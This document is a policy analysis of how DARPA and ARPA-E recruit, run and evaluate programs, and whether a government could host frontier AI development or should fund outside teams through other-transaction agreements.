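The usual reply is that people do not join DARPA for the money. On its recruiting page, DARPA promises "unparalleled freedom", a place in history and bragging rights, but says little about pay beyond calling it competitive. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2016 DARPA publication as saying that people are inspired by work that affects the well-being and even the survival of their fellow citizens. Azoulay and colleagues also describe the job as a prestigious career stepping stone, and list former program managers who went on to run a university, a federal agency and, in Arati Prabhakar's case, DARPA itself. Because the tour is short, a recruit gives up only a few years of higher earnings.

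DARPA's record is good evidence that an agency of its size can recruit while paying less than industry. It keeps about 100 program managers in post and replaces about a quarter of them each year. According to Nextgov, the highest-paid of the first twelve recruits had earned $240,000 in industry, and DARPA's largest package was $150,000. A company's chief executive was willing to join on those terms.

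But the pay cut has grown. The top industry package in that group was 1.6 times DARPA's best offer. A researcher who gave up OpenAI's average stock award for DARPA's maximum salary would lose more than $2.1 million over a two-year tour, before counting the lost OpenAI salary. Some researchers already have enough money not to mind, and they may be the most promising recruits. But they are also likely to own the most shares, so they would have the most to sell before they could start.

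The job would also be less attractive at a host. A program manager gets to design a program and spend the government's money on it, typically between $10 million and nearly $50 million at ARPA-E. That rare opportunity is a large part of what the agencies offer in place of higher pay. A frontier AI team has only a handful of jobs with comparable freedom. Most of its members work on one part of a shared model, such as the training data or the software that keeps thousands of chips running together, and they could do the same work at a company for several times the pay. Being one of, say, 200 engineers also carries less prestige than running a DARPA program.

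Hiring would be harder still because a host would need hundreds of people from the same small group of AI specialists, and the companies competing for them could raise their offers at any time. DARPA needs only a few people from any one field because it spreads its hundred or so program managers across biology, materials, aircraft, electronics and many other areas. If the host's staff turned over at DARPA's rate, a team of 200 would need 50 replacements every year.

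OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and persuaded several well-known researchers to turn down better-paid offers, largely because of its mission. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, partly so that it could offer employees a financial stake. It had decided that it needed equity to grow beyond its founding group, even though its staff did not face federal ethics rules or a fixed term.

A government host might do somewhat better than this suggests. Some researchers would accept a large pay cut to work on national security or AI safety, and the UK's AI Security Institute has attracted people from leading laboratories to test models. A national emergency could persuade many more. Under present conditions, the government could probably use the special hiring authorities to recruit a few dozen excellent people to lead an AI effort or oversee companies that do the work. It is unlikely to recruit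 and keep the several hundred specialists a host would need unless Congress raises both the number of positions and the pay.

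## Term-limited program managers and how they run a program

A few dozen excellent recruits can run an ARPA agency because each program manager directs a large amount of work by people outside the government. At ARPA-E, according to Azoulay and colleagues, a program manager usually spends up to 18 months of a 36-month term designing a single program, which might then split $30 million among ten teams. The teams belong to companies, universities and national laboratories, which the agencies call "performers". While designing the program, the manager also looks after projects left by a departing colleague.

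One program manager at DARPA compared the job to conducting an orchestra: the conductor plays no instrument but has to understand them all.

### Finding a gap and pitching a program

An agency can influence a program's subject through whom it hires. ARPA-E might recruit a geologist hoping for a program on geothermal energy, but the geologist is then fairly free to pursue something else. Some recruits come from unexpected fields. Joshua Elliott, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, had a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and had never taken a computer science class. A month before he was due to take leave to run a start-up, Elliott got a call from a DARPA program manager he had met once, asking if he would like to interview.

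New program managers at ARPA-E look for what the agency calls "white space". The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment, describes two kinds: ideas that hardly anyone has tried, and gaps between what other funders support. For example, when ARPA-E planned a carbon capture program in 2010, the Energy Department had worked on the problem for decades, but only for coal-fired power plants. The new program included gas-fired plants and methods the department was not considering, such as biological enzymes.

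Much of the search consists of talking to researchers. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes how a DARPA program manager in the 1990s became interested in adding germanium to silicon, which changes the material's electrical properties in a way chipmakers might use. Jason Woo, a researcher at UCLA, brought him a chart with two data points. "Two dots don't make a program," the program manager replied, and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The program manager also phoned a researcher at IBM, learned that IBM was looking at the same effect, and gave that researcher about $2 million. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, so the program manager may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing.

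DARPA calls small early grants of this kind "seedlings". It also holds workshops. Some are large annual events where scientists hear about military problems and suggest solutions, while others are improvised. Another program manager told Fuchs that a Nobel Prize-winning chemist came to a discussion of carbon nanotubes two days after getting the call.

These conversations depend on trust, because researchers describe unpublished work to an official who also talks to their rivals. Azoulay and colleagues warn that researchers could stop sharing ideas with an agency that handles them carelessly. Fixed terms probably make trust harder to build, since the official may be working for one of those rivals in three years.

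At DARPA, the program manager then has to persuade an office director and the head of the agency. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions to test such proposals, and the agency still uses them. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight, which in slightly different words are:

1. What is the aim, in plain language?
2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
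3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would change if it worked?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What would it cost?
7. How long would it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, would show whether it had worked?

Answers to the second and third questions show whether a program manager has read the field, and the answer to the fourth shows whether an interesting problem has any practical use. The eighth question has the longest effect, because the tests proposed in answer to it become the milestones by which the agency later judges each project.

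At ARPA-E, the other program managers attack the idea too. The agency borrowed the practice from Intel, where it was called "constructive confrontation". Several former program managers told the National Academies that the worst outcome of a first pitch was that nobody challenged it.

The finished program usually has a numerical target. In 2010 ARPA-E created a program called GRIDS to find better ways of storing electricity for the power grid. To qualify for funding, applicants had to show that their technology could eventually cost $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage. Lithium-ion battery systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour then, according to ARPA-E's announcement of a separate program on electric-car batteries. The target ruled out modest improvements to existing products but left applicants free to choose the chemistry. Azoulay and colleagues add that $100 became the energy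 industry's usual benchmark.

The picture of a lone program manager inventing a program is somewhat idealized, at least for DARPA. The stealth aircraft, one of the agency's most famous successes, started with Chuck Myers, an official elsewhere in the Pentagon, who described the concept to the deputy head of a DARPA office in 1974. That office assigned Ken Perko, a program manager it had recently recruited from the Air Force, to contact aircraft companies. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, examined nine cases and concluded that atypical programs are common.

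### Choosing the performers

ARPA-E next publishes a call for proposals. Applicants usually send a short concept paper first, and the agency encourages those with the better papers to write a full proposal. By the end of 2015 the agency had received 10,227 concept papers, and about 5 percent of applicants got through both stages. Outside experts score each full proposal, and applicants may respond to the experts' criticisms. The program manager then recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's director makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. A colleague handles any proposal on which the program manager has a conflict of interest.

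DARPA does without outside reviewers because it worries that they mark down novel ideas. The National Academies cite a randomized experiment in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals. But they also cite a study of medical research grants in which projects with worse review scores later produced fewer publications, citations and patents. The scores evidently contain useful information, even if they are biased against novelty. ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but lets the program manager overrule them. Azoulay and colleagues attribute ARPA-E's caution partly to politics, since clean energy is easier for Congress to attack than defense.

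ARPA-E keeps reviewers' scores, so researchers can check how often program managers go against them. For *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) obtained the agency's internal records on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. The sample left out "open" programs, which accept ideas on any energy topic and in which several program managers share the decisions. Reviewers had rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its scientific merit, the applicants' qualifications and the management plan. Goldstein and Kearney combined the four ratings into one score, using the agency's weights, and averaged the scores across reviewers.

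Goldstein and Kearney then worked out which proposals ARPA-E would have funded if it had strictly followed peer-review scores. Its electric car battery program, for example, received 74 proposals and selected nine, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest average score. A selected proposal that scored below the cut-off counts as "promoted". They repeated this for every program in the sample.

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. The share was 52 percent when Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of the average, and 47 percent when they used the highest score. If program managers had followed the average scores exactly, no projects would have been promoted. If they had ignored the scores completely, about 69 percent would have been, the same as the share of full proposals that ARPA-E turned down. So their choices were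 much closer to ignoring the ranking than to following it.

Still, the scores had some influence. An extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average, program managers tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers, and especially those that at least one reviewer rated highly. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 2 would tend to beat one with three 4s. The finding about disagreement weakened when Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for proposals with at least one high rating remained.

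The 55 percent figure probably overstates how boldly program managers chose. A typical proposal had only three reviewers, so one harsh score could push a project below the line. Program managers also want several approaches to the same problem. If the four best-rated proposals all use the same battery chemistry, a sensible program manager may fund two of them and a lower-rated proposal that uses a different one. An earlier version of the analysis, which the National Academies commissioned, put the share at 49 percent, ranging from about 30 percent in some programs to 91 percent in others, so much apparently depends on the individual program manager.

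DARPA also routinely funds rival approaches. One program manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to pay for six teams because he could not tell which technology would win, and a group of four might have left out the right one. *The DARPA Model* adds that rival teams can learn from one another, and program managers often make them present their results at joint meetings.

Program managers sometimes choose a team for reasons that a scoring panel would find hard to accept. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, program manager Robert Taylor chose a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the defense contractor Raytheon because he thought the team was a better "cultural fit".

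The obvious danger is favoritism. Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), in *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, matched DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 with its program managers' careers and called a recipient "connected" if the program manager had worked or studied there. Connected recipients received roughly $16 million to $20 million each on average, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the others. The gap is consistent with favoritism, but it could also reflect size, because a large company or university has more former staff and students and is therefore more likely to be connected by chance.

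Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that program managers favor organizations they are connected to because they know what those organizations can do. Connected recipients went on to produce more patents and citations, but only in programs run by the person they were connected to, which counts against simple cronyism. However, the paper is a preliminary draft, and patents are a poor measure of military research. A program manager might also give a former employer the most promising part of a program, which would produce the same pattern.

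### Quarterly reviews

ARPA agencies keep supervising scientists after funding them, while most public research funders leave them alone once they have the money. At ARPA-E, each team negotiates milestones before it starts, then reports to the program manager and meets with him or her every quarter. The most important milestones are "go/no-go" points, which a project has to pass to be sure of continuing.

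Each quarter the program manager rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. In the National Academies' data, 55 percent of the quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. About a third of red projects had improved by the following quarter.

When a team misses a milestone, the program manager tries to find out why. The target may have been too ambitious, in which case the manager can lower, postpone or drop it. If the team meets a target easily, the manager may make later ones harder. ARPA-E added or deleted milestones in at least 45 percent of projects. The share of projects with any milestone changes is probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes to existing milestones.

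Program managers can also change a project's budget and length. On average they added $0.2 million and half a year to awards that averaged $2.3 million. Of the 440 projects that the National Academies counted, they ended only 25 early, or about 6 percent, and nearly all of those were rated red at the end. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that program managers changed projects frequently, and more in response to poor performance than to strong performance.

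A six percent cancellation rate is low for an agency that expects many of its projects to fail. Perhaps the awards are so short that a struggling project has nearly run out of money by the time its failure is clear. Active management at ARPA-E has mostly meant revising projects while keeping cancellation as a threat.

Close supervision may also discourage the researchers it is supposed to help. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, lets its scientists change direction as they please. A study by Azoulay and two other economists found that the institute's scientists published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants tied them to aims set in advance. Azoulay and colleagues argue that ARPA agencies also explore, but mostly through the program manager, who chooses the problem and funds several approaches to it. If so, the agency needs program managers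 with better judgment than ordinary grant officers.

### What rotation gives and what it costs

The timetable makes it hard for ARPA-E program managers to stay until their own programs end. A manager who spends 18 months designing a program whose projects then run for three years would have to stay 54 months to see them finish, which is 18 months longer than the normal term. Even with extensions, 70 percent of projects in the National Academies' data had at least one change of program manager.

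The National Academies found no sign of the damage they had expected from changes of program manager. Projects that changed hands were no more likely to end early or finish with a red rating, and they were slightly more likely to lead to a patent application. ARPA-E pays technical support contractors, from firms such as Booz Allen Hamilton, partly to smooth these transitions. It may matter more that the research team usually stays the same, so a new program manager can ask the team about earlier work.

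Rotation brings in managers who have fresh knowledge of a field and no stake in the projects their predecessors chose. ARPA-E's program managers cannot make a career at the agency, so they have little reason to build a record of safe decisions. An official in the Energy Department's electricity office told the National Academies that the office's program managers stayed for a very long time and developed constituents, which made robust debate difficult. Some ARPA-E program managers also said that the term limit made them work harder.

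Term limits also weaken accountability. A program manager whose choices turn out badly may already be back at a university or company, and the failure will not necessarily affect their next job. Other researchers do notice who was good at the job, which gives program managers some reason to choose well. But energy technology can take decades to reach the market, so colleagues often have to judge program managers before anyone knows whether their programs worked.

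The agency can also lose knowledge, because the people who sustain its culture keep leaving. It relies on new program managers learning from colleagues when they pitch programs and defend their choices of performers. DARPA also has offices with their own long-term goals, and some have supported related technologies for decades. ARPA-E's budget was too small for that when the National Academies studied it.

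Giving program managers more freedom also makes an agency more dependent on their talent. A weak grant officer who has to follow the reviewers' ranking will still fund mostly respectable projects, but a weak program manager can waste an entire program. A director who keeps overruling a good program manager can do the same.

### Loose and strict management

DARPA has not always managed its projects closely. Under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who became director in 1961, the agency relied on choosing the right people and gave its office directors and program managers a great deal of independence. Ruina cared more about scientific quality than immediate military use. He encouraged them to accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without a competition and use money that did not expire at the end of the year.

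Heilmeier was much stricter. He gave every DARPA order what he called a "wire brushing" to make sure it had concrete deliverables and milestones. Fuchs's version of Heilmeier's questions has only six, and three are about measuring success or progress. Management loosened again in the 1990s. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tightened it by tying funding to go/no-go reviews, typically held after six to nine months.

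A program from Tether's time, which aimed to use light to carry signals inside computer chips, shows the stricter style. In the first phase, teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working devices. Those that passed had two years to design networks connecting the devices, with measurable milestones every six months. The third phase dealt with transferring the technology to someone who would use it. Established companies such as IBM, HP and Sun Microsystems led all but one of the teams, because DARPA then often required universities and start-ups to work under a large company. The universities' share of DARPA funding fell by nearly half under Tether, and many computer scientists complained that the agency they had known was gone.

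Fuchs thinks they exaggerated. She interviewed more than fifty people about four chip technologies and found that program managers under Tether still looked for research directions, funded several groups and brought them together in much the same way as before. The main change was that they brought together industrial teams instead of individual scientists. Her evidence comes from one DARPA office, so other parts of the agency may have changed more.

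This history bears on a claim by Azoulay and colleagues that an ARPA agency's practices depend on one another. They suggest that copying only some of the practices would work less well than copying them all. A program manager who has spent a year studying a field is better able to overrule reviewers. Overruling them produces riskier projects, so the program manager needs the power to change or stop those that go wrong. People good enough to use these powers well will not take the job without them, and the agency can hire such people quickly only if it is exempt from the ordinary rules.

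But Azoulay and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet tested how the practices interact. DARPA's history suggests that the practices depend on each other less than the argument implies, since ARPANET dates from the 1960s, when the agency supervised its researchers lightly. Program managers with good judgment seem to be necessary, while quarterly milestones may be more useful in some programs than others. Parts of the Energy Department have since copied ARPA-E's concept papers, workshops and cancellable agreements without its hiring exemption. Comparing their results with ARPA-E's would be a better test than anything available so far.

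### A team that has to stay

In an ARPA program, the people who know the technology in most detail work for the performers, and they can stay when the program manager leaves. Lockheed built DARPA's stealth prototype, which flew successfully in 1977. The Pentagon then handed the program to the Air Force and skipped the usual prototype stage, and Lockheed delivered the first F-117A stealth fighter in 1981. DARPA could move on because Lockheed's engineers already knew how to build the aircraft.

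A government host of frontier AI would be in Lockheed's position. Its own staff would have to remember why a training run failed, which mixtures of data they had tried and how they kept thousands of chips working together. They can write some of this down, but much of it is practical skill that new staff learn by working beside people who already have it. ARPA-E's good record with handovers is weak evidence that a host could retain this skill, because it covers only changes of manager.

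Suppose a host trained one new model a year and gave its whole staff three-year terms, with a third leaving each year. Two-thirds of the people who trained the first model would still be there for the second, one-third for the third, and none for the fourth. With six-year terms, half would still be there for the fourth model, but the host would still be dismissing its most experienced engineers every year.

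It would make more sense to rotate only the few people who choose research directions and let the engineers stay, because those few benefit most from having no stake in old projects. The Pentagon's main special hiring authorities were not designed for this, since their six-year limit applies to both engineers and managers.

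## What evaluations of ARPA agencies have found

The case for copying DARPA rests mostly on a short list of famous inventions. Few studies have compared an ARPA agency's results with another funder's, and most of those concern ARPA-E's early years. They suggest that ARPA-E's projects produce more inventions than similar projects elsewhere in the Energy Department, but they don't show that those inventions reach the market more often. None of the studies examines research that the government hosts.

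### Why success is hard to measure

An ARPA agency expects many of its projects to fail and hopes that a few will do well enough to justify the rest. Such successes are so rare that an evaluator may find none. Suppose one in every thousand projects at an ordinary agency transforms an industry, and an ARPA agency doubles that rate. After 200 projects, the chance of having no such success would be 82 percent for the ordinary agency and 67 percent for the ARPA agency. If an agency had none, Congress would learn very little about which kind it was. After 1,700 projects, the expected totals would be 1.7 and 3.4, and the ordinary agency would still have more successes about one time in six. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure the frequency of such rare ideas in time to help politicians decide whether to keep an agency.

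The successes also arrive late. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives the example of magnetic tape. In the mid-1980s, a dollar's worth of tape held less data than a dollar's worth of printed paper, and the amount seemed to have leveled off, so a reviewer might reasonably have given up on tape. It had overtaken paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, whereas an ARPA-E project typically lasts three years.

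DARPA has existed long enough for its successes to appear, but it has kept most of its internal data closed. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had received access to its archives, both historians of a single DARPA program on machine intelligence. Ebrahimi and colleagues obtained data through freedom-of-information requests, but they compared DARPA's recipients only with one another, so their results cannot show whether DARPA does better than other funders.

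Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind. She seems to be right about the rarest successes, though that position also suits a director who has to defend a budget. Researchers have therefore counted papers, patents, new companies and private investment, which come sooner and more often.

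### More patents, and no fewer papers

Congress ordered the National Academies assessment, which covered ARPA-E's first six years. The committee found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing" but thought it was too early for a stronger verdict. It did not weigh the agency's benefits against its costs, because the data did not exist.

Its most useful evidence comes from Anna Goldstein, a consultant to the committee, who compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other Energy Department offices. The Office of Science funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds applied work on clean energy.

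| Office | Awards with at least one paper | Awards with at least one patent | Award money per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| EERE | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and slightly longer than the Office of Science's, which explains some of the gap in papers. Once Goldstein adjusted for these differences, awards from the two produced papers at the same rate. EERE is the fairer comparison for patents, because the Office of Science funds basic research, which isn't expected to produce many. ARPA-E awards had three times the odds of leading to a patent that EERE awards had, and other inventors were more likely to cite the resulting patents.

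Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018), in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, looked for awards that had produced both a paper and a patent. Their 2017 working paper covers nearly 4,000 awards that the department made to outside organizations, mostly businesses and universities, between 2010 and 2015. ARPA-E's awards had at least five times the odds of producing both, compared with similar awards from the rest of the department. For example, if 2 percent of the similar awards produced both, five times the odds would mean about 9 percent of ARPA-E's did. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors more spending on innovation, rounded this up to "five times more likely" in its *Fact of the Week* (2018).

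These early counts missed a lot of patents, because an ARPA-E project took four years on average to get one. By March 2026 the agency had spent $4.21 billion on more than 1,700 projects, and its teams had 1,240 patents, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. That is about $3.4 million per patent, less than half the earlier figure. ARPA-E's projects and the other offices' projects have all had more time to produce patents, so the lower figure doesn't show that ARPA-E has improved or widened its lead.

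Patent counts can also mislead. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that first proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some researchers file four or five patents where one would do, to impress their funders. ARPA-E teams have a reason to impress their program managers, who can cancel projects and may well encourage teams to file. Some of the agency's advantage could therefore come from extra filing rather than extra invention, although the citations suggest that many of the patents were useful.

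The same few people produced much of this evidence. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee, and Kearney was one of its consultants. They had access to records that other researchers lacked, but replication by an unconnected group would be reassuring.

### Start-ups and the market

In 2017 the Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E, arguing that private investors were better placed to finance energy research. ITIF (2017) replied that the agency helped move research into use in ways that the Department of Energy's older offices did not. If so, companies funded by ARPA-E should do better commercially as well as technically.

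*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010, its first year of awards. The study covered 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. Besides ARPA-E's 25, these included companies that EERE had funded that year, companies that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged, and a large remainder with no link to either office. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, and repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched companies.

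Start-ups funded by ARPA-E later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies. In the matched group, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 3.2 times. Companies funded by EERE had no such advantage, so government funding alone doesn't explain the result. Rejected ARPA-E applicants had no advantage either, which counts against the idea that the difference arose because inventive companies tend to apply.

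The study found no statistically significant difference between ARPA-E's start-ups and the other companies in the venture capital they raised through 2017, in whether they survived through 2019, or in whether they were bought or went public. With only 25 ARPA-E companies, it could not show that the agency's support had made no commercial difference, though many readers took it that way. The best estimate in the matched group was that ARPA-E's start-ups raised about 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 5.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large advantage.

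The rejected applicants did much worse, raising venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of unconnected companies. ARPA-E's money may have rescued companies whose technology was unusually risky or expensive, or its program managers may have recognized the better companies. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because ARPA-E did not choose recipients by lottery. The rejected group may also be unrepresentative. ARPA-E published descriptions of their proposals partly to help them find partners, and those who agreed may have been the ones who most needed help.

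Supporters of ARPA-E objected to the study in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020). An agency spokesperson complained that it left out companies that grew from ARPA-E's university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that the study covered only companies that already existed when the awards began because it had to compare like with like. David Danielson, a former ARPA-E program manager whose investment firm had backed ten of the agency's start-ups, found $230 million in venture capital that the study had missed. This would change the comparison only if the researchers' databases missed less of the other companies' funding, which Danielson did not show. He also counted more failures among ARPA-E's start-ups than the study did.

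Arun Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, made a better objection. He said the agency's job was to research breakthrough technologies, and that others were responsible for getting them through the expensive stage before sale. The National Academies committee had noticed the same gap in a power electronics program. It liked the choice of projects but worried that most of the big manufacturers had stayed out, so there might be nobody to make the devices if they worked.

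Paschkewitz and Patt (2023), both former DARPA program managers, go further in *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*. They argue that the United States has too few ways to spread inventions, so founding "ARPAs for everything" will not help much. The article is an opinion piece, but ARPA-E's start-ups had many patents and no clear commercial advantage, which is consistent with its argument.

### Whether DARPA's fame is selective

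A skeptic can object that people chose DARPA's famous inventions after they knew which projects had succeeded. Any agency that spends billions of dollars over six decades will have some successes, and few people remember the failures. The list also includes work that DARPA shared with others. The Air Force and Navy, for instance, did most of the development of GPS. To judge DARPA fairly, one would need to know how many projects it funded, what other funders achieved with similar money, and which inventions would have appeared without it.

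Danielson's preferred measure of ARPA-E was the companies worth $1 billion or more that came out of its projects. In 2020 there were three (QuantumScape, Sila Nanotechnologies and Ginkgo Bioworks), with a combined value of $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything ARPA-E had spent. Dividing by total spending is better than only listing winners, but other investors had also paid for those companies, and the result depends heavily on the date. Ginkgo accounted for $4.2 billion of the total. It went public in September 2021, and by August 2024 its shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value.

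Comparison-group studies avoid this problem because researchers choose the awards or companies by a rule that ignores outcomes, then count the failures along with the successes. Goldstein's studies are therefore good evidence that ARPA-E's reputation for invention is not only selective memory, but they provide much less evidence about DARPA.

The closest equivalent for DARPA is *An organizational perspective to funding science* (Colatat, 2015). It draws on interviews with 39 program managers and DARPA-funded scientists, and compares DARPA-funded collaborations in MIT invention reports with similar ones that had other funding. The DARPA-funded work was at least 6 percentage points more likely to bring together people who had not collaborated before. This supports the claim that program managers connect researchers who would otherwise not meet. However, the comparison covers only one university,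 and new collaborations aren't necessarily productive.

There is decent evidence that ARPA-E's methods, or its choice of projects, yield more inventions on average. But skeptics can still point out that no study has shown that DARPA produces world-changing technology at a higher rate than other funders would with the same budget.

### The copies and the exemptions

ARPA-E differs from EERE in its hiring rules, program managers, reporting line and purpose, so comparing the two offices cannot show how much the exemptions contribute. The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) is a more revealing case because it had similar exemptions but a much weaker reputation.

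Congress created HSARPA in 2002 within the new Department of Homeland Security. The law let it hire under the same special authority as DARPA, and the department could use other transactions. But HSARPA's director reported to an undersecretary who also ran the department's other research. In 2006 a new undersecretary reorganized that research into six divisions, which received most of the money. HSARPA kept a small portfolio of riskier projects.

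DARPA also reports through an undersecretary, so the reporting line cannot fully explain HSARPA's difficulties. In an account of its own success, DARPA says that its credibility helps protect its budget and independence when projects fail. People remember DARPA for the internet, and even if that memory is selective, it helps the agency when it is under threat. HSARPA had no comparable success to point to. Its task may also have hurt it. According to Azoulay and colleagues, HSARPA was supposed to find gaps in the operations of bodies such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service that technology could fill. An agency with that job will feel pressure to deliver usable equipment soon, while the ARPA model seems best suited to technologies that few people have explored.

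HSARPA's history suggests that an agency can have the exemptions and still fail to become another DARPA. But HSARPA is only one case, and its poor reputation seems to be based more on this history than on any measurement of its projects.

The health version, ARPA-H, is too new to settle the matter. Congress created it in 2022, and its first programs date from 2023. If its projects take as long as ARPA-E's to produce patents, the earliest are only now approaching that point. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that an existing agency could find out sooner which features matter if it varied the length of its program managers' terms, the frequency of reviews or the size of awards, and compared the results.

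### Funding, not hosting

If energy research is a fair guide to AI, a government could probably get more AI inventions from outside teams by funding them through an agency like ARPA-E than through an ordinary grant office. Those inventions may not find a market without further help.

These findings provide almost no evidence about whether a government could host frontier AI development, because every study compares some outside performers with others. Goldstein left out projects led by the Energy Department's national laboratories, the awards that most resembled research inside government. Patents and papers would also be poor measures of a government host's success, because it might keep its best results secret. Testing whether hosting works would require giving a government team and a private laboratory similar money, computers and goals, then comparing the models they trained.

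Paschkewitz and Patt praise one federal agency that did its own research. In the 1920s and 1930s, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, ran wind tunnels and test aircraft and gave companies data they could use directly in their designs. However, Paschkewitz and Patt chose this example knowing how well American aviation turned out, and the companies built the airplanes.

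## Contracts outside the procurement rules

A government that cannot hire several hundred AI specialists can still pay the companies that employ them. The Pentagon increasingly does this through "other transactions", agreements exempt from most procurement rules. In 2025 it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it was in court with one of them, Anthropic, after a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its model.

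### Research agreements and prototypes

An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a procurement contract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover it and the two sides can write most of the terms themselves. Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and gave it to DARPA in 1989.

The Pentagon has separate legal authorities for research and prototypes. The U.S. Code's *Research projects* covers basic, applied and advanced research. It lets the Pentagon pay in advance, which federal law normally forbids. As far as practicable, the work must not duplicate other Pentagon research and the government must not pay more than half the cost. For five years, the Pentagon can also refuse freedom-of-information requests for a company's proposal, and for business plans and technical information the company submitted in confidence.

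The prototype authority is in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The word "prototype" suggests a machine, but the section also counts a proof of concept, a business process and a new military use for a commercial product. Trying out a commercial AI model on intelligence reports would probably qualify. At least one of these conditions has to hold:

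- A "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution does a significant part of the work.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A nontraditional contractor is one that has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year. Companies of any size can qualify, including very large technology companies.

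Expensive agreements need approval from senior officials.

| Expected cost to the Pentagon, including options | Who approves | What the official has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special approval | Meet one of the four conditions |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit or the Missile Defense Agency | Find in writing that an other transaction is essential to the project's success |
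| Prototype, over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive, or one of the same three directors | Find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and give Congress's defense committees 30 days' notice |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | One of several senior officials, including the same three directors | Make the same national security finding and notify the committees at the time |

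The section sets no upper limit on the size of an agreement. DARPA's director could pay a company $600 million to train a frontier model by approving the agreement in writing and waiting 30 days. Finding the money would be harder, since $600 million is about a sixth of DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2021.

Once a company has completed a prototype, the Pentagon can buy the product in quantity without another competition, if it chose the company competitively for the prototype. This is a large part of the attraction for companies, but the risk is that a competition for a small prototype can decide who gets a very large production deal. In 2018 the Pentagon announced a production agreement of up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a little-known company that had worked on a cloud-computing prototype through the Defense Innovation Unit. Oracle protested, and GAO ruled that the Army, which had signed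 the deal, lacked the authority for it, partly because the prototype agreement had not provided for production. Congress loosened the rule in 2022, so the Pentagon no longer has to mention production when it invites proposals.

### What falls away and what remains

The ordinary rules require some companies with large Pentagon contracts to divide their costs between government and commercial work in prescribed ways. These companies may also have to certify that the cost figures behind a negotiated price are accurate and complete. Companies working under an other transaction agreement normally don't have to do either.

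Other transactions are also exempt from the Pentagon's standard data-rights clauses, which set who may use and share software or technical data, largely according to who paid to develop it. The military and the company negotiate these rights instead. For an AI project, that could include whether the company may train on the military's data and who keeps the resulting model.

Losing bidders have less recourse than they do with ordinary contracts. GAO generally refuses to hear protests against the award of an other transaction, but it will consider a timely complaint that the agency should have used an ordinary contract. Oracle won on a version of that argument. Federal judges have disagreed about how far they can review these awards.

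Some controls still apply to other transactions. Officials have to use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and the procurement ethics law bars them from leaking one bidder's prices to another. GAO can examine a company's records if the agreement is worth more than $5 million and the company has had another agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. The companies that other transactions are meant to attract are therefore the most likely to avoid an audit.

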